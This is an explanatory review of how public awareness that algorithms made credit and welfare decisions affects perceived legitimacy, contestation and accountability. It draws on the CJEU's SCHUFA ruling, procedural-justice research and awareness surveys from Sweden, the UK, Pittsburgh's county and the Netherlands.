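# Public awareness of automated decisions and its effect on legitimacy

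## What it means to know that an algorithm decided

Governments, lenders and courts use software to decide, or to help an official decide, who gets a benefit, a loan or a prison term. The people affected often do not know this. Researchers in law, political science and psychology have asked whether knowing changes how much people trust the decision, whether they challenge it, and whether any politician is held accountable for it.

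A person can know that an algorithm contributed to a decision without knowing which facts counted against her or who owes her an explanation. *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes a German case in which a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. OQ knew about SCHUFA's part in the refusal. She asked the company what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the items that went into the score, and their weights, as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. Those partners generally do not have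 the details of the calculation, so the lender probably could not have explained the score.

### What counts as an automated decision

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or that an official makes largely from software's output. At one extreme, a program rejects an online credit application and no employee looks at it. In a less automated case, a caseworker sees a risk score and nearly always follows it. At the other extreme, an official reads a machine-written summary along with many other documents, and whether the decision counts as automated depends on how heavily the official relies on the summary.

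Most definitions of automated decision-making are broad. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, include any system with authority "partially or fully delegated to algorithms", whatever the technology. Their examples range from the British Home Office's rule-based immigration decisions to the machine-learning model that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses to assess risk in benefit claims. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers both systems that replace an official's judgment and systems that only assist it, including those that only show an officer a score or summary during the decision. It excludes decisions that do not directly affect anyone's rights, interests or privileges.

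Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. On a strict reading, it would not cover a credit score that a bank employee then acts on, because the score only prepares the decision. The CJEU rejected that reading in OQ's case. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse in almost all cases. The GDPR's duty to tell people about automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved", applies to such decisions. An applicant's right to know can therefore depend on how closely a bank follows a score, which she cannot observe.

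General awareness is knowing that organisations use algorithms for a certain kind of decision, while case awareness is knowing that an algorithm played a part in one's own case. Many people could say that banks score their customers and still not think of it when a bank turns them down. A survey that asks whether lenders use algorithms measures only general awareness.

Public registers of algorithms could in principle provide general awareness, but they are sparse. Mark and Morison cite an audit finding that the Dutch public register listed only 5 percent of the AI systems that government bodies reported, and they say the UK's central register still had few entries years after its launch. Agencies sometimes withhold information deliberately. The French family benefits agency at first rejected requests for its welfare-scoring code, arguing that disclosure would "give fraudsters the keys".

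Case awareness usually has to come from a notice, which tells a person that there is a decision and, where the law requires it, that an algorithm contributed. Reasons go further by explaining why the person received that particular result. OQ had the equivalent of a notice but lacked reasons.

### Believed legitimacy and actual legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy, which surveys and experiments measure, is the belief that a decision or institution is rightful and that people should accept it. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision or institution is rightful regardless of what anyone believes, which requires some benchmark of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the idea of perceived legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate if its members have a certain faith in it.

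Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats legitimacy as a matter of what people believe and argues that accuracy does not guarantee it. Even a benevolent system that works well can face a legitimacy crisis if people cannot see who wrote its rules or on what grounds it acts. Abiri infers that opacity is itself a defect in legitimacy, because people who are not given reasons cannot form the beliefs that make authority rightful.

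That inference is less secure for people who do not know that anything is opaque. Suppose an applicant believes that a careful official weighed her file, when an unlawful program rejected it. She may find the refusal entirely proper. Perceived legitimacy is then high only because she does not know how the decision was made, while normative legitimacy is low. If disclosure then lowers her trust, it has corrected a mistake. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it, and that their merely believing it legitimate is not enough. By that test, acceptance based on a mistake about who decided does very little to establish legitimacy. A high trust score among uninformed people is therefore not necessarily good, nor is a fall in trust necessarily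 bad.

Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. Input legitimacy comes from participation and representation, as when a parliament debates whether a welfare office may use a scoring program. Output legitimacy comes from results that work for people, such as money reaching the right claimants on time. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness of the process between input and output. *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) applies all three to government algorithms. Telling people that software decided bears most directly on throughput legitimacy. For a single decision, the closest term is procedural justice, which is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision rather than of its result.

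### From a decision to a successful challenge

Contestation means challenging a decision by complaint, internal review, appeal or lawsuit. The usual starting point for studying it is *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), which long predates the algorithms and examines why so few injuries become disputes. Its example is people living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer and do not know it. A person first has to recognise the injury (naming), then hold someone responsible (blaming), then ask that party for a remedy (claiming). A dispute exists only once that party rejects the claim. Most people drop out at the early stages, and naming may matter more than any later stage.

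For an automated decision the path has five steps:

1. The person learns that there is a decision.
2. She learns that software was involved.
3. She learns the ground: which data and which rule produced the result.
4. She has the means to appeal.
5. She wins a ruling that reaches other people in the same position.

People may not know that a decision was made about them at all. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2018 complaint that Facebook's tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. Women who never saw an advertisement had no refusal to object to. As one of the lawyers said, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing," and they struggled to find plaintiffs.

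A break at the second step has a subtler effect. Someone who blames a careless clerk for a program's decision can still appeal on the facts of her own file, and she may win. But she will not ask whether the program has misjudged thousands of others, so she will not challenge the system itself.

Like OQ, a customer in Austria got stuck at the third step. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Without knowing why she had been refused, she could not show what had gone wrong. Under the judgment in her case, summarised in the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand which of her data the firm had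 used, and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over the algorithm would not, because hardly anyone could understand it.

American benefit claimants face similar problems. Gules-Guctas (2023), in *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, used interviews, court opinions and depositions to trace how errors in automated benefit decisions became lawsuits. Claimants had no explanation, lacked the understanding to identify the error, and found it futile to ask at official hearings. They tended to see the decision as an anomaly because it conflicted with how the agency had treated them before. If suspicion starts this way, first-time applicants are worse off because they have no earlier treatment to compare with the decision.

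The fourth step takes persistence and legal grounds. In the cases Gules-Guctas studied, success depended on claimants' persistence and on whether they could bring a due process claim, the argument that the state must follow a fair procedure. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner in October 2018, lost there in June 2020, and received the CJEU's ruling in December 2023. The Austrian customer won a final judgment that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, and then had to go to another court to enforce it.

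SCHUFA told the CJEU that the questions before the court had no clear bearing on OQ's case, because it had given her enough information and had already erased the disputed score. If the judges had agreed, OQ would have had her score deleted, but other borrowers would have gained nothing. The court answered the questions anyway, and such a ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

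In a hypothetical case, a program wrongly refuses 1,600 people, and half of those remaining get past each of the first four steps. Then 800 learn of the decision, 400 learn of the software, 200 learn the ground for refusal, and 100 appeal. If the agency told everyone who learned of the decision about the software too, 200 would appeal. If it kept the ground secret from everybody, nobody could contest the program's reasoning, however good the notice. The last step is different because one person's successful appeal can produce a ruling that also helps the 1,500 who never appealed. A system can therefore be challenged even when few people know about it, provided that they persist and the ruling applies to others.

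Political accountability means that elected or appointed officials have to explain a decision system and bear consequences for it. It can start with a journalist or an auditor, but someone still has to find out that an algorithm made the decision.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure, among other benefits, lets people challenge the basis of erroneous decisions and builds trust between them and the decision-makers. The first claim follows fairly directly from the steps above, but the second is an empirical prediction that could easily be wrong.

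Much of the relevant evidence comes from vignette experiments, surveys in which respondents rate descriptions of a situation that researchers have varied at random. In a human/algorithm comparison, half the respondents read that a loan officer refused an application and half read that a computer did. In a told/not-told comparison, software makes the same decision in every version, but only some respondents are told that software made it. The human/algorithm design is common, and a systematic review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), found fourteen studies comparing how fair people consider human and algorithmic decisions, with mixed results.

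The effect of disclosing that a computer made the decision depends on what people believed beforehand, so a finding that people trust the computer less than the loan officer is not enough to predict that disclosure would reduce trust. The table gives invented average trust scores for the same loan refusal, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people assume when told nothing | Told an official decided | Told software decided | Told nothing | Human/algorithm gap | Effect of disclosure |
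|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official decided | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| A computer decided | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| They do not think about it | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The human/algorithm gap is the same in every row, but the effect of disclosure varies. Subtracting the score of people told nothing from the score of people told about the software gives −1, 0 or +0.5. The 3.5 in the bottom row is arbitrary. People who give the decider no thought are reacting only to the refusal, and we can't infer from a human/algorithm experiment how they would rate it.

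In real populations, people differ in what they assume about who decided. If 40 percent assume an official, 40 percent assume a computer and 20 percent do not think about it, average trust among uninformed people is 4.3, and disclosure lowers it by 0.3. The human/algorithm gap would overstate this loss more than threefold. A better estimate requires knowing what uninformed people assume, which a human/algorithm experiment cannot measure because it tells every participant who or what decided.

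The table is still too simple, because it assumes that people believe what they are told. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on written comments labelled as human or AI, some participants doubted the labels. Some suspected that AI had written comments labelled as human because the text looked too polished, and some thought a person had written comments labelled as AI because of typos. Participants also liked having no label least. Comments are very different from loan refusals, and someone who states a preference about labels has already noticed that one could be missing, which a refused applicant may never do. Still, this preference is some reason to doubt that saying nothing about who decided has the same effect as saying that a human did.

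An experiment that tells only one group that software made the decision can also be flawed. If that group reads that software refused a loan because of two missed payments, while the other reads only that the lender refused it, any difference in trust could come from knowing that software decided or from knowing the reason. In a clean test, the two descriptions differ only in whether they say that software decided.

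## Why knowing might raise or lower legitimacy

Research on fairness supports conflicting predictions about whether people will see a decision as more or less legitimate when they learn that software made it. Most of that research is about courts, police and employers, so applying it to software takes some inference.

### What makes a procedure seem fair

In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker proposed that people care about the procedure for resolving a dispute as well as about who wins. They distinguished process control (over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears) from decision control (over the result). *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews the three decades of work that followed. People who bargain directly keep both. In an idealised adversarial trial, the parties hand over the decision but still present their own case,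 and before an idealised inquisitor they give up both kinds of control. An applicant whose file goes straight into a scoring program is much like someone before an inquisitor, and she may not even know what evidence the program uses.

Thibaut and Walker thought that people want process control because it improves their chances of a fair result. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later argued that people also treat a procedure as evidence of their standing in a group, so they look for neutrality, trustworthy motives, and polite, respectful treatment. On this account, people value voice, the chance to tell their side of the story, even when they cannot change the result. Gerald Leventhal had already listed six criteria of a fair procedure: consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability, representation and ethicality.

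Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), tested these ideas on people's dealings with the police and courts. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of Chicago residents in spring 1984, and he analysed the answers of 652 who had called the police, gone to court or been stopped by the police in the previous year. They rated how fair and how favourable their treatment and its result had been. Once the statistical model included judgements of fairness, adding favourability explained only about 1 percent more of the variation in people's satisfaction and their views of the authorities. Adding fairness to a model that already included favourability explained 24 percent more on average.

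Satisfaction with the result was more closely tied to the fairness of the result (a standardised weight of 0.44) than to the fairness of the procedure (0.33). Views of the authorities were more closely tied to the fairness of the procedure (an average weight of 0.43) than to the fairness of the result (0.23). Learning who decided may therefore change an applicant's view of the bank or the welfare office more than her view of the refusal.

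Tyler also estimated how much each criterion contributed to the judgement that a procedure was fair. The table gives those weights. Its last column gives the inferred change to expect when someone who had assumed an official made the decision learns that software did.

| Criterion | What the survey asked | Weight | Expected change on learning that software decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to be fair | How hard the police or judge tried to be fair | 0.30 | Down, because a program does not try, although the agency that chose it may have |
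| Honesty | Whether officials lied or did anything improper | 0.23 | Up if the agency volunteers the fact, down if a journalist exposes it |
| Ethicality | Whether officials were polite and cared about the person's rights | 0.21 | Down, unless a member of staff also deals with the person |
| Representation | How much chance the person had to present her case and influence the decision | 0.17 | Down if nobody will hear her |
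| Decision quality | Whether officials got the information they needed and brought the problem into the open | 0.17 | Up or down, depending on how accurate she thinks software is |
| Correctability | Whether she knew of somewhere to complain | 0.14 | None, unless the notice explains how to appeal |
| Lack of bias | Whether her race, sex, age or similar traits affected her treatment, or officials took sides | 0.07 | Up for people who expect prejudice from officials |
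| Consistency | How her experience compared with her past, her expectations and other people's experience | 0.04 | Up, because a program applies the same rule to everyone |

Software looks best on consistency and bias, which have the lowest weights, and worst on the effort to be fair, which has the highest. If the weights held for automated decisions, disclosure would usually make a procedure seem less fair.

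Tyler's weights for Leventhal's criteria may not hold. Four earlier studies of the criteria had found consistency the most important. In Tyler's sample, consistency had a higher weight in disputes (0.12) than in other contacts (0.03), although the difference was not statistically significant. People who apply for the same subsidised flats probably compare themselves with one another more than people who call the police do. Bias may have a low weight because only 11 percent of respondents reported any, and something that varies little within a sample can't explain much. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because someone who already thinks a judge was fair may conclude that the judge tried hard.

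The result for correctability suggests that a line about appeals may not win people over. Only a third of respondents knew of an agency that would take a complaint. Knowing of one had almost no correlation with perceived fairness (0.04), and the weight of 0.14 appears only after adjusting for the other criteria.

### How openness could earn acceptance

The legal scholar Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that American agencies should be more open with people about automated decisions. Due process requires the state to give a person notice and a chance to be heard when it threatens something important, such as her medical benefits. Some automated systems ended benefits without warning. Others sent notices but kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so people learned little about the reasons. Citron expects poor notices to discourage some people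 from asking for a hearing. Those who get one may face an officer who presumes that the computer is right, a tendency known as automation bias.

Citron wants agencies to keep audit trails, test their software thoroughly, publish most source code and teach hearing officers that computers make mistakes. Officers would also have to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.

One objection is cost, since a claimant may need an expert to decipher the program. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, judges weigh the person's interest and the likely benefit of an extra safeguard against the government's interests, including expense. Citron replies that this test gives the wrong result for software if judges look at one case at a time. Suppose an expert charges $30,000 to look for a flaw that may have cost one claimant $2,000. The expense is not worthwhile for her alone.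 But if the flaw affects 500 people, correcting it saves them $1 million and costs hardly more than correcting it for one person. Even a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw is then worth $100,000.

Openness could also make politicians answerable. Programmers often change a rule when they code it, and neither voters nor legislators see the change. Colorado's benefits system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and Citron could not establish whether programmers or officials had come up with the question. A notice that software made the decision would not have revealed this, because somebody had to examine the program's rules and trace them to whoever was responsible.

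Citron mainly argues that openness makes decisions more accurate and easier to challenge. This bears on normative legitimacy, not directly on how people feel about the decision. Openness would also raise perceived legitimacy if people noticed that officials corrected errors, or if the chance of correction made the procedure seem fairer to them.

Giving reasons for a decision is a more limited kind of openness than full disclosure, but it might do more to increase acceptance. An applicant can judge whether a lender's reason for refusing her is a good one, even if she could not follow the full algorithm. Full disclosure may also expose guesswork and compromises she would never have suspected. On this view, an agency that explains its reasons gets most of the acceptance that openness can bring and avoids some of the damage.

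Justifications do not reliably persuade people, though. MacCoun cites a study in which patients who sued over medical injuries considered fewer than 15 percent of the explanations they received satisfactory. He also cites research suggesting that disadvantaged people readily accept "placebic explanations", which have the form of a reason but little content. Because people can reject a true explanation or accept an empty one, trust alone is a poor measure of how well an agency explained itself.

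### How disclosure could cost acceptance

In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending small car-accident claims to mandatory, nonbinding arbitration. MacCoun describes how many litigants who would previously have settled privately chose a hearing instead, and the share of private settlements fell from 92 to 45 percent. Both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money, although officials had expected them to care mainly about money and delay. If applicants for benefits also want to tell their side, they lose something they value when a program decides their claims without hearing them, even if the decision is correct and takes only a second.

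Disclosure could lower legitimacy by drawing people's attention to the loss of a human hearing. Someone who thinks an official read her letter believes she has had a hearing of sorts, and a notice about the program ends that belief. Kees van den Bos, a psychologist who worked with Lind, found that a lack of voice affects people less when it is implicit than when someone makes it explicit. He and his colleagues also found that the procedure affected people less when they learned the result first. A notice on the application form should therefore damage trust more than the same notice below a refusal.

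People also complain that computers treat them as numbers. Tyler and Lind argue that a courteous official shows a person that she counts, whatever the official decides. A study of people in injury lawsuits found that the perceived dignity of the procedure explained more of their satisfaction with the result than the length of the case or its cost to them. An applicant might infer from a bank's automated refusal that the bank did not think she was worth anyone's time.

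The effect of learning that a program made a decision may depend on what a person thinks of human decision-makers. In Tyler's survey, 79 percent thought the authorities generally treated people unequally, and 28 percent thought people like themselves got worse treatment than average. Somebody who expects contempt from a caseworker may be relieved to hear that a program decided, but she may also suspect that the agency built its prejudices into the program. Disclosure could therefore raise trust in one group and lower it in another, and an experiment that reports only the average would miss both changes.

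People can also have a voice in automated decisions. A caseworker can interview a claimant and enter her answers before the program runs, or hear her appeal afterwards. The prediction that people will lose trust is strongest for systems that offer neither an interview nor an appeal.

### Whether people care only about the result

People's trust in a decision may depend only on whether it goes their way. If so, telling a refused applicant about the algorithm will hardly change her opinion, because the refusal has already settled it. Some findings fit this. In one study that MacCoun cites, people who did not yet know the result preferred the procedure that would serve them best, and judged procedures by how well they were treated only after learning the result. The psychologist Linda Skitka found that when people had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence, they thought a conviction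 unfair no matter how fair the trial had been. The trial's fairness did affect their judgement when they were unsure of the defendant's guilt.

That exception matters for automated decisions because applicants often can't tell whether the result is right. A man whose pension stops because a database lists him as dead knows there is an error, and he probably won't care whether a clerk or a program made it. A woman with a patchy credit record can't be sure whether a decision about her is right. Lind and van den Bos argue that people in her position use the procedure as a clue to whether they can trust the authority, an idea they call fairness heuristic theory. Learning that a program made the decision should therefore change her opinion more than his.

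People's behavior also conflicts with the claim that only results matter. Litigants in civil lawsuits from nine American states had to decide whether to accept an arbitrator's award or go to trial. Their choice was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, in which people who are pleased with everything may rate both the procedure and the result highly.

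Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, suggest a way to combine the two positions. Across 45 studies, they found that the fairness of a procedure typically has a larger effect when the result is bad. Disclosure should then matter more to people who are refused a loan than to those who get one. If a lender approves nine applications in ten, most applicants might care little about the disclosure, while the tenth who are refused might care a great deal.

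### When acceptance justifies power

David Beetham's test already counts against an agency keeping quiet about its program, even if disclosure would lower trust and the program makes fewer mistakes than the agency's staff did. Other philosophers have tried to say more exactly what is wrong with acceptance that depends on a mistaken belief.

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that principles of justice must be public. People in a just society know the principles that govern their institutions and know that others accept them too. A principle fails this condition if it would lose support once people knew about it. The agency's policy seems to fail it too if claimants would reject the policy on learning how the program ranks them.

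A demand for publicity seems reasonable if computer systems govern access to housing, income and liberty. One can object that Rawls had the basic institutions of society in mind, and that a credit score is too minor to count. But software now decides a good deal of what people can get. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, uses the term Automatic Authorities for computer systems that exercise power over "what we may know, what we may have, and what our options will be".

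The scope of the demand is less clear. A government could publish the rules of every scoring program without ever telling individuals that a program had scored them. That would satisfy publicity about principles and provide some general awareness, but no case awareness. Rawls's argument therefore supports a public register more directly than it supports letters to individuals. A duty of individual notice requires the further premise that people must be able to check whether officials followed the public rules in their own case.

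Under Bernard Williams's critical theory principle, acceptance of a justification does not count if it was produced by the power being justified. Suppose a welfare office hides the fact that a program makes its decisions, and claimants accept them because they think caseworkers made them. The office caused the belief on which this acceptance depends, so it can't cite the acceptance in its own defence.

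The principle may rule out too much, since schools teach respect for courts and nearly every institution shapes the beliefs of the people under it. Williams's answer was to ask whether people would still hold the belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. A told/not-told comparison only approximates this test, for one fact, by measuring whether people's acceptance survives learning that software decided. Trust might fall because people dislike computers for no good reason, which would not show that the office lacks a justification. And if the office published everything and nobody read it, it is not clear that the office caused the ignorance.

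In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argued that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can participate and understand the grounds. Heavy reliance on algorithms can take away both, even if results improve. Notice would not remove this worry, because a claimant who knows that a complex model scored her still cannot follow the decision or argue with it.

Nobody can inspect a judge's mind either, and the reasons a judge gives may not be the real causes of the ruling. But a party can answer those reasons, and a higher court can reject them. Danaher's argument is also stronger for machine-learning models that even specialists can't fully explain than for programs that encode eligibility rules. An expert with the code could work out what a program of the second kind does, at some expense, so the main obstacles are secrecy and bad records.

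### Procedures that only look fair

Trust can also rise after disclosure for bad reasons. MacCoun warns that people's desire for voice and dignity leaves them open to manipulation, because an authority can provide the appearance of a fair hearing much more easily than a fair result. He describes a settlement conference where the lawyers agreed on terms, but one feared that his client would insist on her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took the client into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement.

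In 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested the effect of such gestures in a work simulation where an experimenter set students' workload. One group had no say. A second group heard a demanding but tentative schedule and gave their views, and the experimenter then announced an easier one. He told a third group that the demanding schedule was final, then invited their comments, listened, and repeated his decision. The third group thought the procedure was less fair than the second group did, but fairer than the group with no say did. They also felt more in control than the group with no say, although he had told them they could not change anything.

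An agency might discourage people from challenging its decisions, even wrong ones, by announcing its algorithm politely and adding a comment box that nobody reads. In a survey of 996 workers who had lost their jobs, how they were treated during the dismissal correlated most strongly with whether they filed a claim, more so than how much money they expected to win. Follow-up interviews after four months suggested that the treatment influenced the claims rather than the reverse. Some of the claims that good treatment prevented may have had no merit, but the effect doesn't depend on whether a claim is valid.

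MacCoun's warning has limits. A fair procedure may win people over because it is fair. Many of the best-established effects also come from disputes between private citizens, where no powerful body gains from the loser's acceptance. Members of ethnic minorities who identify weakly with the wider society give fair treatment less weight when deciding whether to accept an authority's decision, so the people with the most reason to be suspicious are not always the easiest to placate.

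He suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what determines the result. For an automated system, that could mean counting how often an applicant's comments or a human review changed the decision. Applicants' trust would be misplaced if, for example, 80 percent of them trusted a review that reversed one decision in 10,000, while independent checks found errors in one decision in 20.

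The table sets out the rival predictions for a refused applicant who had assumed that an official decided and now learns that software did.

| View | Trust | Contestation | Political accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness earns acceptance | Rises if reasons and a working appeal come with the notice | Rises, and one correction can help many people | Rises if outsiders can trace the program's rules to officials |
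| Losing voice costs acceptance | Falls, especially if she had a good opinion of officials | Rises as people look for someone who will listen | Rises only if complaints reach politicians |
| Only the result matters | Hardly changes | Depends on how harmful and how obvious the error is | Follows visible harm, with or without notice |
| A procedure that looks fair pacifies people | Rises even if her comments change nothing | Falls, whether or not the decision is right | Falls, because fewer complaints reach anyone |
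| Nobody can follow the algorithm | May fall, because the notice reveals a decision that she cannot understand | Hardly changes, because she cannot find a ground for appeal | Stays weak, because officials cannot explain the system either |

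## Surveys of how many people know

Disclosure can change people's views only if they do not already know that software made the decision, and most people seem not to know. In surveys, fewer than one in four adults say they have heard of automated decisions about benefits or loans.

Sweden has the longest series of survey figures. *Attityder till automatiserat beslutsfattande i offentlig sektor* (Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, 2025) reports answers to the national survey of the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which has asked the same question four times since 2018. For the United Kingdom, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covers eight uses of AI. For *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), Lin, Schwanke, Farzan and colleagues surveyed residents of the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh. *Most Dutch people do not know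 their rights when algorithms decide* (2026), from the trade news site PPC Land, describes a survey commissioned by the Dutch data protection authority.

| Place and date | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, September–December 2024 | 1,713 people from a random sample of residents aged 16 to 90 | Did you already know that computers make some public-sector decisions? | 23% yes |
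| UK, October–November 2024 | 3,513 members of a randomly recruited panel | Have you heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits? | 18% yes |
| UK, same survey | The same people | Have you heard of AI that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan? | 24% yes |
| Allegheny County, April–May 2021 | 1,566 volunteers from a university's research registry | Do you know of any algorithm that the city or county uses in its decisions? | 8% yes, 25% unsure |
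| Allegheny County, same survey | The same people | Which of these local tools have you heard of? | 66% at least one |
| Netherlands, April 2025 | 1,480 members of a citizens' panel | Is an algorithm the likely reason that an applicant never gets to view social housing? | 36% probably or very probably |
| Netherlands, same survey | The same people | Is an algorithm the likely reason that several large employers reject an applicant? | 39% probably or very probably |

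Awareness in Sweden barely changed between 2018 and 2024, although agencies and municipalities automated more of their decisions in those years. It was 20 percent in 2018, 22 percent in 2019, 20 percent in 2022 and 23 percent in 2024. People also seem to learn little about automation from receiving an automated decision. Swedish adults file a tax return every year, and the Tax Agency has gradually automated more of its checks and final decisions, so many of the 77 percent who said in 2024 that they did not know had probably received such a decision.

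Even 23 percent may be too high. The Swedish questionnaire first stated that computers make more and more decisions about citizens, then asked whether people had known this, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they hadn't. The word "computers" could also have affected the answers. Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk say in *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*, an English paper on the same survey, that they kept the word so that the years would be comparable, and that "AI" might have produced slightly different results. Half of the people contacted replied, but only 30 percent of those aged 20 to 24 did.

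In the UK, 93 percent of respondents had heard of driverless cars, 90 percent had heard of facial recognition in policing, and 61 percent had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT. These technologies get far more media coverage than benefit and loan assessments. Awareness of the assessment tools had not risen significantly since the first round of the survey. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reports that this round surveyed over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022. Chatbots became familiar over the next two years, but this apparently did little to make people aware of programs that score them.

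The gap between 8 and 66 percent in Allegheny County comes from how the researchers asked. From a list of local tools, 52 percent of respondents recognised smart traffic lights, which few people would think of as an algorithm that makes public decisions. Predictive policing came second, at 29 percent. Fewer people recognised the tools for child welfare screening, pretrial risk assessment and rehousing, all of which were in use at the time. So more than 8 percent had heard of some local tool, but far fewer than 66 percent knew about the ones that affect families or defendants. The respondents had volunteered for earlier research and probably know more about local government than their neighbours do. Lin and colleagues weighted the answers by age, gender, ethnicity, education and income, but this would not correct for that difference in knowledge.

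### Where people hear about it and who knows least

Most people who know about these systems did not learn about them from the agency that uses them. In Allegheny County, 48 percent of those who had heard of public algorithms named the news as a source, 26 percent classes or workshops, and 24 percent direct experience. The last figure includes decisions about friends and relatives, so fewer than a quarter had learned of an algorithm from a decision about themselves.

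Lin and colleagues found that people who had dealt with a local government service were 2.8 times as likely to know of a public algorithm as people who had not. For tools in a particular service, the ratio ranged from 1.2 in transport to 14.6 in public housing. Awareness can be very low even when the ratio is high. If half the residents had dealt with a service and 8 percent of all residents knew of an algorithm, a ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 12 percent of those who had dealt with a service knew of one, compared with 4 percent of everyone else.

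In Germany, awareness of algorithms varies greatly with age and education. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, commissioned representative surveys in 2018, 2020 and 2022. The share of people who had heard the term "algorithm" rose from 72 percent in 2018 to 81 percent in 2022. Among people with a university-entrance certificate or a degree, the share who knew little or nothing about the term fell from 31 to 17 percent. Among those with the lowest level of schooling, it fell by only seven points, to 68 percent.

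Some of this gap is due to vocabulary. Only 54 percent of the least educated Germans had heard of the term "algorithm", but 75 percent had heard of "artificial intelligence". People over 60 were also more familiar with "artificial intelligence" (82 percent) than with "algorithm" (69 percent). A questionnaire about algorithms will therefore make older and less educated people look less informed than one about AI.

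Awareness also varies with digital skills. In the Dutch survey, 88 percent of people who rated their digital skills as high thought they encountered algorithms or AI every day, compared with 44 percent of those who rated their skills lowest. People with poor digital skills are harder to survey. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 222 people by telephone because they were offline or preferred it, and still thinks its sample contains too few people with low digital skills.

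Disadvantaged people sometimes know more than others about public algorithms. Non-White residents of Allegheny County were 1.87 times as likely as White residents to know of them, and people in Pittsburgh were twice as likely to know as people in the suburbs. People can learn of these algorithms either through schooling or through contact with public services. Someone with little education who has spent years dealing with a housing office may know more about its software than a graduate who has never needed its help. People with little education who are applying for services for the first time probably know the least.

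### Suspecting software in one's own case

Surveys rarely measure case awareness, meaning whether people know that a particular decision about them was automated. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked people whether they had used chatbots, but not whether AI had ever assessed them for a loan or a benefit, because people would probably find that difficult to say. A person who does not know that a program rejected her application cannot report it to an interviewer. Pollsters can ask about a particular automated decision when it becomes a public scandal, as British exam grades did in 2020, but most decisions never do.

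AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* reports, from fieldwork and workshops in eight European countries, that people affected by welfare automation lacked information about which systems were in use and how they affected their rights. This finding is closer to case awareness, but it does not show how many people lack this information.

The Dutch researchers came closest to measuring case awareness. They asked respondents to read six scenarios and judge how likely it was that an algorithm was responsible. When someone shopped for party supplies online and then saw advertisements for them, 87 percent suspected an algorithm. Only 36 percent did when a housing applicant was never invited to a viewing. That scenario came from the real case of a man called Jason, who requested his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first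 stage of selection.

People seem to notice an algorithm when it visibly reacts to something they have just done, but a housing applicant sees no reaction. Real applicants are probably even less likely to suspect an algorithm than the survey respondents were, because the respondents were already answering questions about algorithms when they read the scenario.

In the same survey, 19 percent said an organisation had at some point made a decision against them without being able to explain why. Of these, 44 percent complained to the organisation, 5 percent contacted the data protection authority and 39 percent did not complain at all. Among those who did not complain, 31 percent did not know that they could, and 27 percent did not know where or how. Only about 110 people did not complain, so the last two percentages are rough. The question was about unexplained decisions of any kind, although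 PPC Land at one point describes them all as automated.

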